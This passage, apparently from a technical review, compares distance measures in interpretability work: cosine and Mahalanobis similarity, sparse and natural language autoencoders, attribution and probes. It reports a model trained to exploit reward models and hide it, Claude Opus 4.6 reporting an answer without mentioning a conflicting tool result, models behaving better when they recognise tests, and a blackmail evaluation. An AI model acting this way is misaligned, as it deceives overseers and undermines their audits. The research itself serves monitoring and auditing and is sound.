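A search always returns results, so users need to see the distances as well as the texts. In one case from that study, a model had to answer a yes-or-no question about a passage. The average distances to neighbours with the same answer and those with the opposite answer were almost equal (0.16 to 0.17). The neighbours therefore didn't support one answer over the other, which a user reading only the retrieved texts could easily have missed.

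### How length changes the ranking

Euclidean and cosine distance differ only in how they treat length. The squared Euclidean distance between a query q and a stored activation x is ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2(q · x). The first term is the same for every stored activation, so the ranking depends only on

‖x‖² − 2(q · x)

The ‖x‖² term in squared Euclidean distance penalizes long activations. Many retrieval systems instead rank by the plain dot product q · x, which favours long activations, while cosine similarity divides out the length. The three measures can each rank a different activation first. In this example, the query has length 10, and the best value in each of the last three columns is in bold.

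| Stored activation | Angle to query | Length | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30° | 20 | 12.4 | **0.87** | 173 |
| B | 45° | 8 | **7.1** | 0.71 | 57 |
| C | 80° | 200 | 198.5 | 0.17 | **347** |

Euclidean search also tends to return short activations unless the store contains a nearly exact match. Among stored activations at an angle θ to the query q, the nearest is the one with length ‖q‖ cos θ, which is shorter than the query. At 60 degrees, it is half as long. This is a problem only if length is at most weakly related to what the investigator is looking for.

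### The case for ignoring length

One reason to ignore an activation's length is that each block takes only a normalised copy of the residual stream as input. Length still affects how much later updates change the activation's direction, but this matters more for predicting what later layers will do than for finding texts with similar content. At some tokens, most of the length also comes from massive activations, which carry little information about the text.

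In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) give a second reason to use cosine. They look for the direction in activation space that makes a model refuse requests. To test a candidate direction, they add it to the activations of harmless prompts and measure how closely the result matches the activations of harmful prompts. They use cosine for this because Euclidean distance would penalise differences in how strongly the model expresses refusal, and they only want to know whether it refuses.

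This argument holds only if the activations are suitably centred, because otherwise cosine distance is affected by the strength of a behaviour. Stronger refusal lengthens one component of the activation and leaves the rest alone, so it changes the angle too. Suppose the rest of the activation is (10, 0) and refusal adds 2 or 4 to the second coordinate. The results, (10, 2) and (10, 4), are about 10 degrees apart. Subtracting the shared part, (10, 0), first gives (0, 2) and (0, 4), which have the same direction, so their cosine distance is zero. The example also counts against Siu and colleagues' further claim that cosine does not depend on where the origin is.

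### Are the angles arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus made the best-known argument against cosine in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024). They studied recommender models that assign a vector to every user and item and predict a rating from the dot product of the two. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0, and a user has the vector (2, 1). The predicted ratings are 3 and 1. Tripling the first coordinate of every item and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 3 changes the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8. If the training objective depends only on the predictions, it has the same value for both versions, so the cosine between the items could have been almost anything.

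Dot products between a user and an item stay unique, as Steck and colleagues point out, but the dot product between the two items rises from 0 to 8 in the example. Retrieval compares vectors of the same kind, so switching from cosine to dot products would not help. The Mahalanobis distance between the items would stay the same.

Bouhsine proposes training on unit vectors, which solves the problem by ruling out the stretched versions. Image-text models such as CLIP and many sentence-embedding models are trained this way. Some commercial embedding services also return unit vectors, including OpenAI's and Google's as of April 2025, according to *Semantics at an Angle* (2025). For all of these, Euclidean and cosine distance give the same ranking.

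The defence of cosine does not cover the residual stream, because training does not hold its activations to length 1. Bouhsine concedes this for deep networks, where dropout and weight decay can each favour a scaling of the coordinates that nobody chose. The recommender trick also fails here, because stretching a coordinate changes the output of the normalisation layers. The stream can be rotated without changing the model's output, but rotation preserves every angle. The cosines in the residual stream are therefore real properties of the trained model, even though they do not necessarily reflect meaning.

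The critique applies more directly inside attention. Attention scores are dot products between queries and keys, so unless the model normalises these vectors, a researcher could stretch the keys along some dimensions and shrink the queries to match without changing any output. The objection to cosines between items therefore also applies to cosines between keys.

Cosine can misjudge similarity even when the model determines the angles between activations. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosine between BERT activations understates the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements, even after they controlled for words having several meanings. A fixed cosine cutoff would therefore miss more true matches among common words than among rare ones. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*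 (2026) proposes a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for a given encoder, which is more useful than a general verdict for or against cosine.

### Three tests from 2020

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, set three minimum requirements for a similarity measure. The first is that it must depend on what the model has learned. To test this, they ranked the training examples by similarity to a test case, using the trained network and then the same network with random weights. A measure failed if the two rankings were too similar. The second is that the nearest example must belong to the class the model predicted, which rules out explanations such as "this is a cat because it resembles this dog."

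The third test merged the original classes at random into two large ones and trained a model to tell the two apart. The nearest example then had to come from the same original class as the input. If cats and trucks were both in class A, a cat should retrieve another cat.

They ran these tests with logistic regression and small neural networks on six datasets of images, text and tabular data. The table gives average success rates for the main measures.

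| Measure | Depends on the trained model | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw input | No | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Cosine, raw input | No | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Euclidean, last hidden layer | Yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Yes | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Euclidean, all hidden layers | Not on every dataset | 84.8% | 69.1% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Not on every dataset | 87.1% | 73.8% |
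| Dot product, last hidden layer | Not on every dataset | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Dot product of gradients | Yes | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Euclidean and cosine distance perform almost equally well at the last hidden layer. The choice of layer matters more. On the third test, the last layer does no better than the raw input, presumably because the model has discarded differences that aren't needed to predict its two merged labels. Two inputs may therefore be neighbours at the last layer only because they led to the same answer, even if the model used different features for each.

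The dot-product measures failed because they kept retrieving a handful of training examples with very large norms, whatever the query was. Activation C illustrates the same problem.

The gradient of an example is the list of rates at which the model's error on that example changes as each parameter changes. Gradient cosine came out best, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it, but its 99.6% is partly built in. For logistic regression they show that

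gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

where x and x′ are the inputs, and r and r′ are the predicted probabilities minus the labels. The first factor can never be negative when the labels match. The measure therefore uses the label directly, which a hidden state does not contain. Matching labels helped little on the third test, where gradient cosine led cosine over all hidden layers by only 1.5 points.

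The second and third tests check whether an explanation looks sensible to a user. None of the three tests checks whether the retrieved example affected the prediction.

### Cosine against Mahalanobis distance

*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* uses neighbours for conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels intended to include the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. For each candidate label it computes

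score = average distance to the k nearest examples with that label / average distance to the k nearest examples with other labels

A low score means the new case is close to examples with that label. The method compares the score with scores for held-out examples, and drops the label if too few of them scored at least as high.

For each combination of model and task, the study lists the settings that gave the highest accuracy and those that gave the smallest correct label sets. Of these 74 settings, 59 use cosine distance and 15 use Mahalanobis distance. Nineteen of the cosine settings compare output probabilities instead of activations, so 40 cosine and 15 Mahalanobis settings compare activations. On one textual entailment task, Mahalanobis distance was best for both BERT-small and RoBERTa-large. The counts make cosine a reasonable first choice for models of this kind, but they don't show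 that it is the better distance, because the study doesn't compare the two with the layer, number of neighbours and use of PCA held fixed.

The label sets often missed their target rate with both distances. In one test set, a small BERT model answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose correct answer was "false". The label sets looked well calibrated overall but often left out the correct answer to these questions. Calibrating each class separately helped but didn't fully solve the problem. A safety monitor built on neighbours could also do well on average but cover the rare class poorly, and the rare class is usually the dangerous one.

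The method stores only training examples that the model classified correctly. This reduces noise in the predictions, but it also excludes the examples the model misclassified, which someone investigating a failure would want to see.

### Hidden states and gradients find different examples

Training-data attribution tries to identify the training examples that contributed to an output. The classic tool, the influence function, estimates how the model's error on the output would change if developers removed one example and retrained. Up to sign, the estimate is

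g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

where g is a gradient and H, the Hessian, records how the gradients change as the parameters change. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) calls this intractable for large language models and describes cheaper substitutes. A method called TracIn drops H and compares the gradients directly, and LESS uses gradient similarity to choose fine-tuning data. Comparing hidden states is cheaper still, so it would be convenient if the two approaches found the same examples.

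Schoenegger and Roth tested this with 12 attribution methods. They fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and scored 1,000 documents for each combination. They then used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a task where guessing is 50% accurate. Accuracy often exceeded 75% between methods of the same kind, but never exceeded 65% between a hidden-state method and a gradient method. They conclude that one kind is not a reliable substitute for the other.

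That conclusion seems right for the methods as they ran them, but they scored nearly all the methods by dot product, so some of the disagreement may come from a few long vectors instead of from different ideas of similarity. They also did not retrain any models to check which method was closer to the truth.

In the retrieved examples, hidden-state and gradient methods both tended to group safety refusals with statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics were unrelated. An investigator tracing a strange refusal could easily get a list of examples about dates.

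Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, measured how far such grouping follows the form of the answer. They rewrote each of five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and JSON, so that they could vary task and format separately. After correcting for noise in individual gradients, the cosine was about 0.4 between different tasks with similar answer formats, and about zero between versions of the same task with different kinds of format. The pattern held in eight models from four families, and from early pretraining onwards.

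The same bias appeared in the data that LESS selected for three benchmarks. For a multiple-choice benchmark, examples answered with a letter were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the original pool. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a gradient-based search for training data resembling harmful examples returned lists, bullet points and maths questions.

These results weaken the 2020 recommendation of gradient cosine, at least for finding neighbours with related content. They do not show that gradients are a poor measure of influence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on answers in the right format often improves benchmark scores, so format may be a large part of what a model learns from an example. They measured only gradients, so the effect of format on distances between hidden states still needs testing. An easy way to test this would be to rewrite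 the query in another format and repeat the search.

### A near neighbour is not a cause

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a search over an entire training corpus. For a passage written by their model, Steerling-8B, it averages the activations over the passage and searches about 11 billion training passages for the nearest by cosine distance. They state that it retrieves similar passages and does not identify causes.

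Madsen and colleagues want similarity scores to reflect the model's own representation, which they say is guaranteed when the encoder used for the search also feeds the model's predictions. But a separate embedding model produced the stored vectors, and a small trained network translates Steerling's activations into that model's space, so a close match depends partly on the translation. In the accuracy test, the search returned the right passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time, but the queries were already in the store, so the test did not involve the translation step.

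A near neighbour in the training data is evidence that the model represents the example and the output similarly, but not that the example caused the output. A model might represent its deceptive answer much like a training passage about fraud because both involve deception, even if it learned to deceive from a reward that favoured misleading answers. Removing the passage would then not change the answer. The cause could also be far from the output if training on one kind of task changed the model's behaviour on another.

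To test whether the retrieved examples caused the behaviour, developers can remove them, retrain, and check whether the behaviour becomes rarer than it does after removing the same number of random examples in the same format. Retraining takes far less compute on fine-tuning data than on a full training corpus. Developers should remove near-duplicates together, because deleting one of a hundred similar examples may have no visible effect even if the hundred jointly caused the behaviour.

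## Judging an explanation by how well it rebuilds the activation

Unlike a search, which can only return stored activations, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) build a new vector for each activation. SAEs build it from a few dictionary directions, and NLAs build it from text. If the new vector is close to the original, researchers say that the directions or the text "explain" the activation, although a small distance alone doesn't show that the explanation is correct.

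### The score of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder gives every dictionary direction, or feature, a strength for the current activation. In the common TopK design it keeps only the largest strengths, often 64 of them, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining direction by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, the d's are features and the z's are their strengths. Training reduces the average squared Euclidean distance ‖x − x̂‖² between the activation and its reconstruction, but doesn't reward features for being understandable to people. A person or another model names each feature later by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common.

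The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation. The fraction explained, FVE, is 1 − FVU. A network that always returned the mean would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. Both averages add up squares, so a few massive activations can decide the score.

### How much PC1 can hide

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. In these layers, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

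To see what this does to the score, split each reconstruction error into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole error. The variance splits in the same way. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, and "content" means everything outside PC1, then

FVU_total = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content

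The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of the total error lying along it. Dropping the first term and rearranging gives

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so the ratio is 1/0.00112, or about 890. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance. The remaining 0.037%, multiplied by 890, is 33% of the variance outside one direction.

| Model | PC1's share | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside PC1 | Ratio |
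|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The total score can also rank models in the wrong order. The Qwen dictionary is 180 times as accurate as the one for Gemma-2-9B by that score, but it is less accurate outside PC1.

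Most of the useful information is also in the variance outside PC1. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four text-classification tasks, such as telling positive from negative reviews. In Qwen-2.5-7B, probes averaged 86% accuracy with or without PC1, but only 39% with PC1 alone, which is close to guessing on these tasks.

The shortcut formula fails when the SAE rebuilds PC1 badly. Qwen Scope, a released set of dictionaries for Qwen models, had a total FVU above 1 at an early layer when applied to every token. The formula predicts a ratio of about 345 there, but the measured ratio was 175 to 220. Computing the error outside PC1 directly is safer and takes only one extra projection.

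### The most important features change from run to run

Delisle and Tan also trained several SAEs on each model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. They ranked each feature by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set it to zero. They counted a feature as recurring if another run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. One would instead expect the features that matter most to the model to be the easiest to find again. The same pattern appeared in seven of the ten models, but not in the two Gemma-2 models, where PC1 holds the smallest share of the variance.

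For example, suppose PC1 is the first of three coordinates and the SAE has to rebuild (600, 0, 0). One run learns the features (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0). At a strength of 500 each, they add up to (600, 0, 0) because their second coordinates cancel. Another run learns (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which work equally well. Any feature from one run has a cosine of only 0.36 with any feature from the other, so none of the four counts as recurring.

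Setting the second feature from the first run to zero changes the output to (300, 400, 0). This output has lost half of PC1 and gained 400 units in a direction where the original had nothing. The change can do a lot of damage to the model's predictions, so the feature ranks as highly important, even though it only helped rebuild a nearly constant signal. Experiments on four models support this account: removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1 caused 88% to 100% of the damage of removing the whole feature.

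Both pairs have zero error, so distance cannot show which is right. Total strength distinguishes both from a single feature along PC1, which needs a strength of 600, while each pair needs 1,000. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on total strength to GPT-2's SAEs, the share of top-50 features that recurred after retraining rose from 6% to 95%. The SAEs stayed equally close to the activations, with error outside PC1 still at 13.9%. The penalty increased the number of features partly aligned with PC1, contrary to what the example suggests, and most of these features now agreed between runs.

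In the affected models, anyone who audits a model by reading its most important features first will mostly be reading fragments of PC1, which another run would replace with different fragments. Written descriptions of these features are also poor. When one language model described GPT-2's top 100 features and a second used the descriptions to predict where each feature would be active, the average AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. When the two models swapped roles, it was 0.67.

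### Taking PC1 out and putting it back

Delisle and Tan propose fixing this by subtracting each activation's PC1 component, training the SAE on what is left, and adding the component back before passing the result to the model. The last step is essential, because when they set PC1 to its overall average at every token in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4.

In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested. Inserting the Qwen reconstruction into the model did 44% less damage to its predictions.

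People who already have an SAE can get most of the gain in stability without retraining by excluding from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This removes at most 4% of the features in use. The top 50 of the remaining features recurred at rates of 77.5% to 96%.

In a more practical test, the researchers edited five features chosen from the top 50 to make the model switch between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they left out PC1-aligned features, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. The corrected lists are better, but still far from reliable for controlling the model. The correction also barely changes the share of features that recur across the whole dictionary, which is between 44% and 68% either way.

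Another option is to change the distance. Training an SAE on whitened activations amounts to replacing Euclidean distance with Mahalanobis distance in the loss, so PC1 no longer dominates. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by 39%, about as much as removing PC1 did, but it raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value. Whitening is therefore a reasonable choice if the aim is only to find features, but a bad one if the reconstruction has to go back into the model.

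### Which tokens to leave out

Leaving out the first token sometimes solves the problem. It cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%, because later tokens have massive activations too. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without its usual start token, PC1 still accounted for 91% of the variance after they excluded the first token.

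For Qwen models, a cutoff on length works better. In two layers of Qwen3-8B, dropping the 0.8% of tokens with the longest activations reduced PC1's share from over 99% to about 3%, and left the FVU outside PC1 only about 3% higher than the total FVU. However, an SAE trained without such tokens reconstructs them poorly. A GPT-2 SAE trained this way had a total FVU of 3.5 on all tokens, much worse than always returning the mean.

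Published scores depend on which tokens are measured and how the activations are scaled. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionary, for example, centres and rescales each activation before encoding it. Its error outside PC1 is 1.03 times the total error when measured on the rescaled activations, but 10.9 times when measured on the original ones. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know the tokens and scaling to interpret a score.

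### Cosine-scored SAEs

Length also affects which features an SAE uses. The standard encoder scores a feature by the dot product of the activation with a direction w, which equals ‖x‖ cos(x, w) when w has length 1. A long activation therefore raises the scores of all the features that point its way, including poorly aligned ones. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replace this score, up to constants, with

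score = ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, w)

The exponent a is learned in training. Setting a = 1 gives the dot product, and a = 0 gives cosine similarity. On Qwen3-8B, an exponent shared by all features settled at about 0.26. When each feature had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

Both kinds of SAE explained 77% of the variance, but the cosine version's features matched human concepts better. When Naihin and Stambler used the single best feature to classify texts in each of eight tasks, average accuracy was 66.7% with the standard encoder and 81.3% with the cosine encoder. Many of the standard SAE's features seemed to detect an activation's length instead of its content. Its features with no counterpart in the cosine dictionary were 22 times as active on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest.

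Despite their name, these SAEs still train on squared Euclidean error and use cosine similarity to choose which features are active. The improvement therefore shows again that equally close reconstructions can be built from very different features. The experiment did not test cosine distance in the loss.

The standard SAE's reported FVE was 0.77 overall but −184 on the longest quarter of activations. Both can't hold for the same tokens under the same kind of average, so the −184 probably reflects a few extreme tokens that the overall average excludes or gives less weight. The advantage of cosine scoring also had exceptions. The standard encoder was 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment, and the advantage disappeared in deep layers of models that use LayerNorm. An automated test of how well descriptions of features predicted their activity found no clear difference between the encoders,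 with about 20% of features passing for each.

### Using text in place of a dictionary

NLAs replace the dictionary with ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation where it would normally receive a token's vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only that description and outputs a vector. The loss is the average of

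‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Two other parts of the training make it readable. Before the reinforcement learning, both copies train on Claude-written summaries of what a language model might attend to in a passage. A KL penalty then keeps the verbalizer's writing close to that starting style.

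The researchers scale the activations to length 1 before measuring the error, which prevents one very long activation from dominating the average. If the activation u and the reconstruction v both have length 1, the squared error ‖u − v‖² is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), or twice the cosine distance, so minimising it maximises the cosine. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) scale both vectors and write the reward in this cosine form.

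If only the original has length 1, the squared error depends on the reconstruction's length as well as its angle to the original. For a reconstruction of length r at an angle with cosine c, the squared error is 1 + r² − 2rc. If c is 0.5, a reconstruction of length 1 has an error of 1, while one of length 0.5 has an error of 0.75, although both point the same way. Training would then favour short vectors whenever the text left the direction uncertain.

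Even when both vectors have length 1, a high cosine isn't necessarily a good result. The variance of unit-length activations is 1 − m, where m is the mean cosine between random pairs. This gives

FVE = 1 − (2 − 2c) / (1 − m)

where c is now the average cosine between activations and their reconstructions. Suppose c is 0.94. If random activations have a mean cosine of 0.6, the FVE is 0.7. If their mean cosine is 0.9, the FVE is −0.2, so it would be better to return the mean every time. A cosine on its own therefore says little about an NLA's quality in a strongly anisotropic layer.

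Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 before it. To test whether the verbalizer encoded information in odd wording, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. But a higher FVE does not reliably indicate a more informative NLA. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained known information.

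### The Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used NLAs to look for problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt gave any obvious reason to. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

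In another case, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA descriptions, it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

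Both findings depend on checks that did not involve the NLA or its reconstruction error. The descriptions alone would have been weak evidence, because NLA descriptions often contain made-up claims. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 24% of claims about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

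Another test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide this, so the correct answer was known. AI agents could identify the cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data when they had access to an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model. Explanations from an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model included individual quirks but not the reward models behind them, so an auditor who had read only those explanations could have missed the main problem.

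### False text can reconstruct almost as well

In 2026, another group of researchers tested whether a small reconstruction error is good evidence that a description is true. Working with Qwen2.5-7B, they trained one NLA on Claude's normal summaries and another on summaries in which they had asked Claude to make every statement false. If a small error were good evidence of truth, the second NLA should end up with either a large error or more truthful descriptions than it started with. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the claims in both NLAs' descriptions were true of the text.

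| Starting summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs' final reconstructions were almost equally close to the original activations, but the NLA with normal summaries made true claims roughly ten times as often. It also became less truthful as its reconstructions improved, which would not have happened if the training objective had rewarded truth.

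One reason may be that Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last words correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few correct words may be enough for most of the score. False statements can also raise the score if they are false in a consistent way, because the reconstructor can learn what kind of passage tends to produce them.

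The experiment used a small model and relatively little data, and Anthropic's NLAs are much more accurate. Reinforcement learning also removed some kinds of error. When the researchers added the same irrelevant sentence to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, presumably because it used up space without helping the reconstruction. False statements can help the reconstruction, though, so this pressure doesn't necessarily remove them.

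### Identifying a state without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this is a problem with the test itself. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words on which a state is active, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the word list to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with a false account of what the state does, would hardly affect the reconstruction error.

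An obvious reply is that changing the wording can change what the model does. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also told it that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They edited the NLA description to say that even numbers were penalised, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link between the state and the choice, but they answer that the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, all of which could respond to the edit in the same way.

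This seems right, but the experiment on the model's behaviour is what narrows the possibilities, and the NLA helped to design it. The reconstruction score is also somewhat related to truth. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, the error rose more on average for true claims than for false ones. Among false claims, those related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, as expected if the score rewards closeness in meaning. However, the differences were noisy, and all the claims were about the input text rather than what the model was doing with it, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

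### What "the model believes it is being tested" needs

Models that recognise a safety test may behave better in it than in real use, so auditors want to detect that recognition even when a model doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 response and generated an NLA description for each token. They counted a response as showing test awareness if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions.

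By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The measure rose when the researchers pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested and fell when they pushed the other way. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic.

The 5% line comes from Anthropic's internal coding sessions, in which the method flagged 2 of 50. With so few sessions, the true rate of false alarms could be above 10%. A response counts as aware if the grader flags the description of any of 50 tokens, so wrongly flagging one description in a thousand would make about 5% of responses count as aware. The researchers recommend the measure only for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly a model believes something.

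It is harder to establish what the flagged state represents. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. Some flagged descriptions fit that reading. For example, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" refers to a well-known science benchmark, but a model could recognise that style in a student's homework. Pushing the activations towards "being tested" doesn't resolve this, because it shows that the NLA can describe a direction researchers have added, but not that the model was using that direction before.

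To support a claim that the model believes it is being tested, researchers would need to separate actual tests from prompts that look like tests. They could collect real requests in exam format and evaluations that read like ordinary requests, and check which the NLA flags. They should also repeat the reading with an NLA trained from different starting summaries, since the wording may come from those summaries. Then they would have to change the state and check the model's behaviour as well as the NLA's output. If the state is a belief about being tested, suppressing it should change behaviour that depends on being observed, across different kinds of task. An equally large change in an unrelated direction should not have this effect.

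A description that doesn't mention testing is weaker evidence still. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and the unexplained part could include the model's suspicion that it is being tested. In an evaluation of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model said it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. Even descriptions of tokens right next to such statements did not mention testing, so an auditor should not treat the lack of a mention as a sign that the model believed the situation was real.

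## Comparing probe and concept directions

If a probe trained on factual lies points in the same direction as one trained on flattery, a single monitor might detect both. Researchers usually check this with ordinary cosine similarity. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, gives the cosines between five probes for each of three behaviours, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It interprets values well below 1 as "genuinely different directions". That can be a mistake, because two probes can point in very different directions and still give nearly the same scores.

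### Why probes need the opposite correction

A probe is a list of weights w, and its score for an activation x is w · x. Suppose a researcher divides one coordinate of every activation by 100. The probe's weight on that coordinate then has to be 100 times as large to give the same scores. Points and probes therefore transform in opposite ways. Whitening multiplies activations by Σ^(−1/2), so it has to multiply probes by Σ^(1/2). That is why Mahalanobis distance between points contains the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹, while the matching similarity between probes contains Σ itself:

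MCS(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

This is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, or MCS. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, and each square root is the standard deviation of one probe's scores. MCS is therefore the correlation between the two sets of scores. A researcher can get it by running both probes on the same activations, without computing Σ.

Suppose the probes w_A = (1, 10) and w_B = (1, −10) act on data with two uncorrelated coordinates, whose variances are 10,000 and 1 respectively.

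cosine = (1 − 100) / (1 + 100) = −0.98

MCS = (10,000 − 100) / (10,000 + 100) = +0.98

The probes rank activations in almost the same order, even though their directions are nearly opposite by cosine similarity. This is because the first coordinate typically moves each score by about 100, while the second moves it by only about 10. Using Σ⁻¹, which is meant for comparing points, would incorrectly give a similarity of −1.00.

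A low cosine can also be misleading. The probe (1, 0) has a cosine of only 0.10 with w_A, but their MCS is 0.995. Two ways of training a deception probe could easily produce probes that differ like this, mostly along directions in which the data hardly vary.

MCS also depends on the dataset, so an MCS value is incomplete unless the dataset is named. For example, if both coordinates had variance 1, the MCS of w_A and w_B would equal their cosine, −0.98.

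### Do truth probes transfer to lies?

Some studies have found that truth probes work well on new topics, while others have found nearly orthogonal truth directions for different tasks. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile these findings in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. The ethics set had 4,000 examples and the others about 1,200 each.

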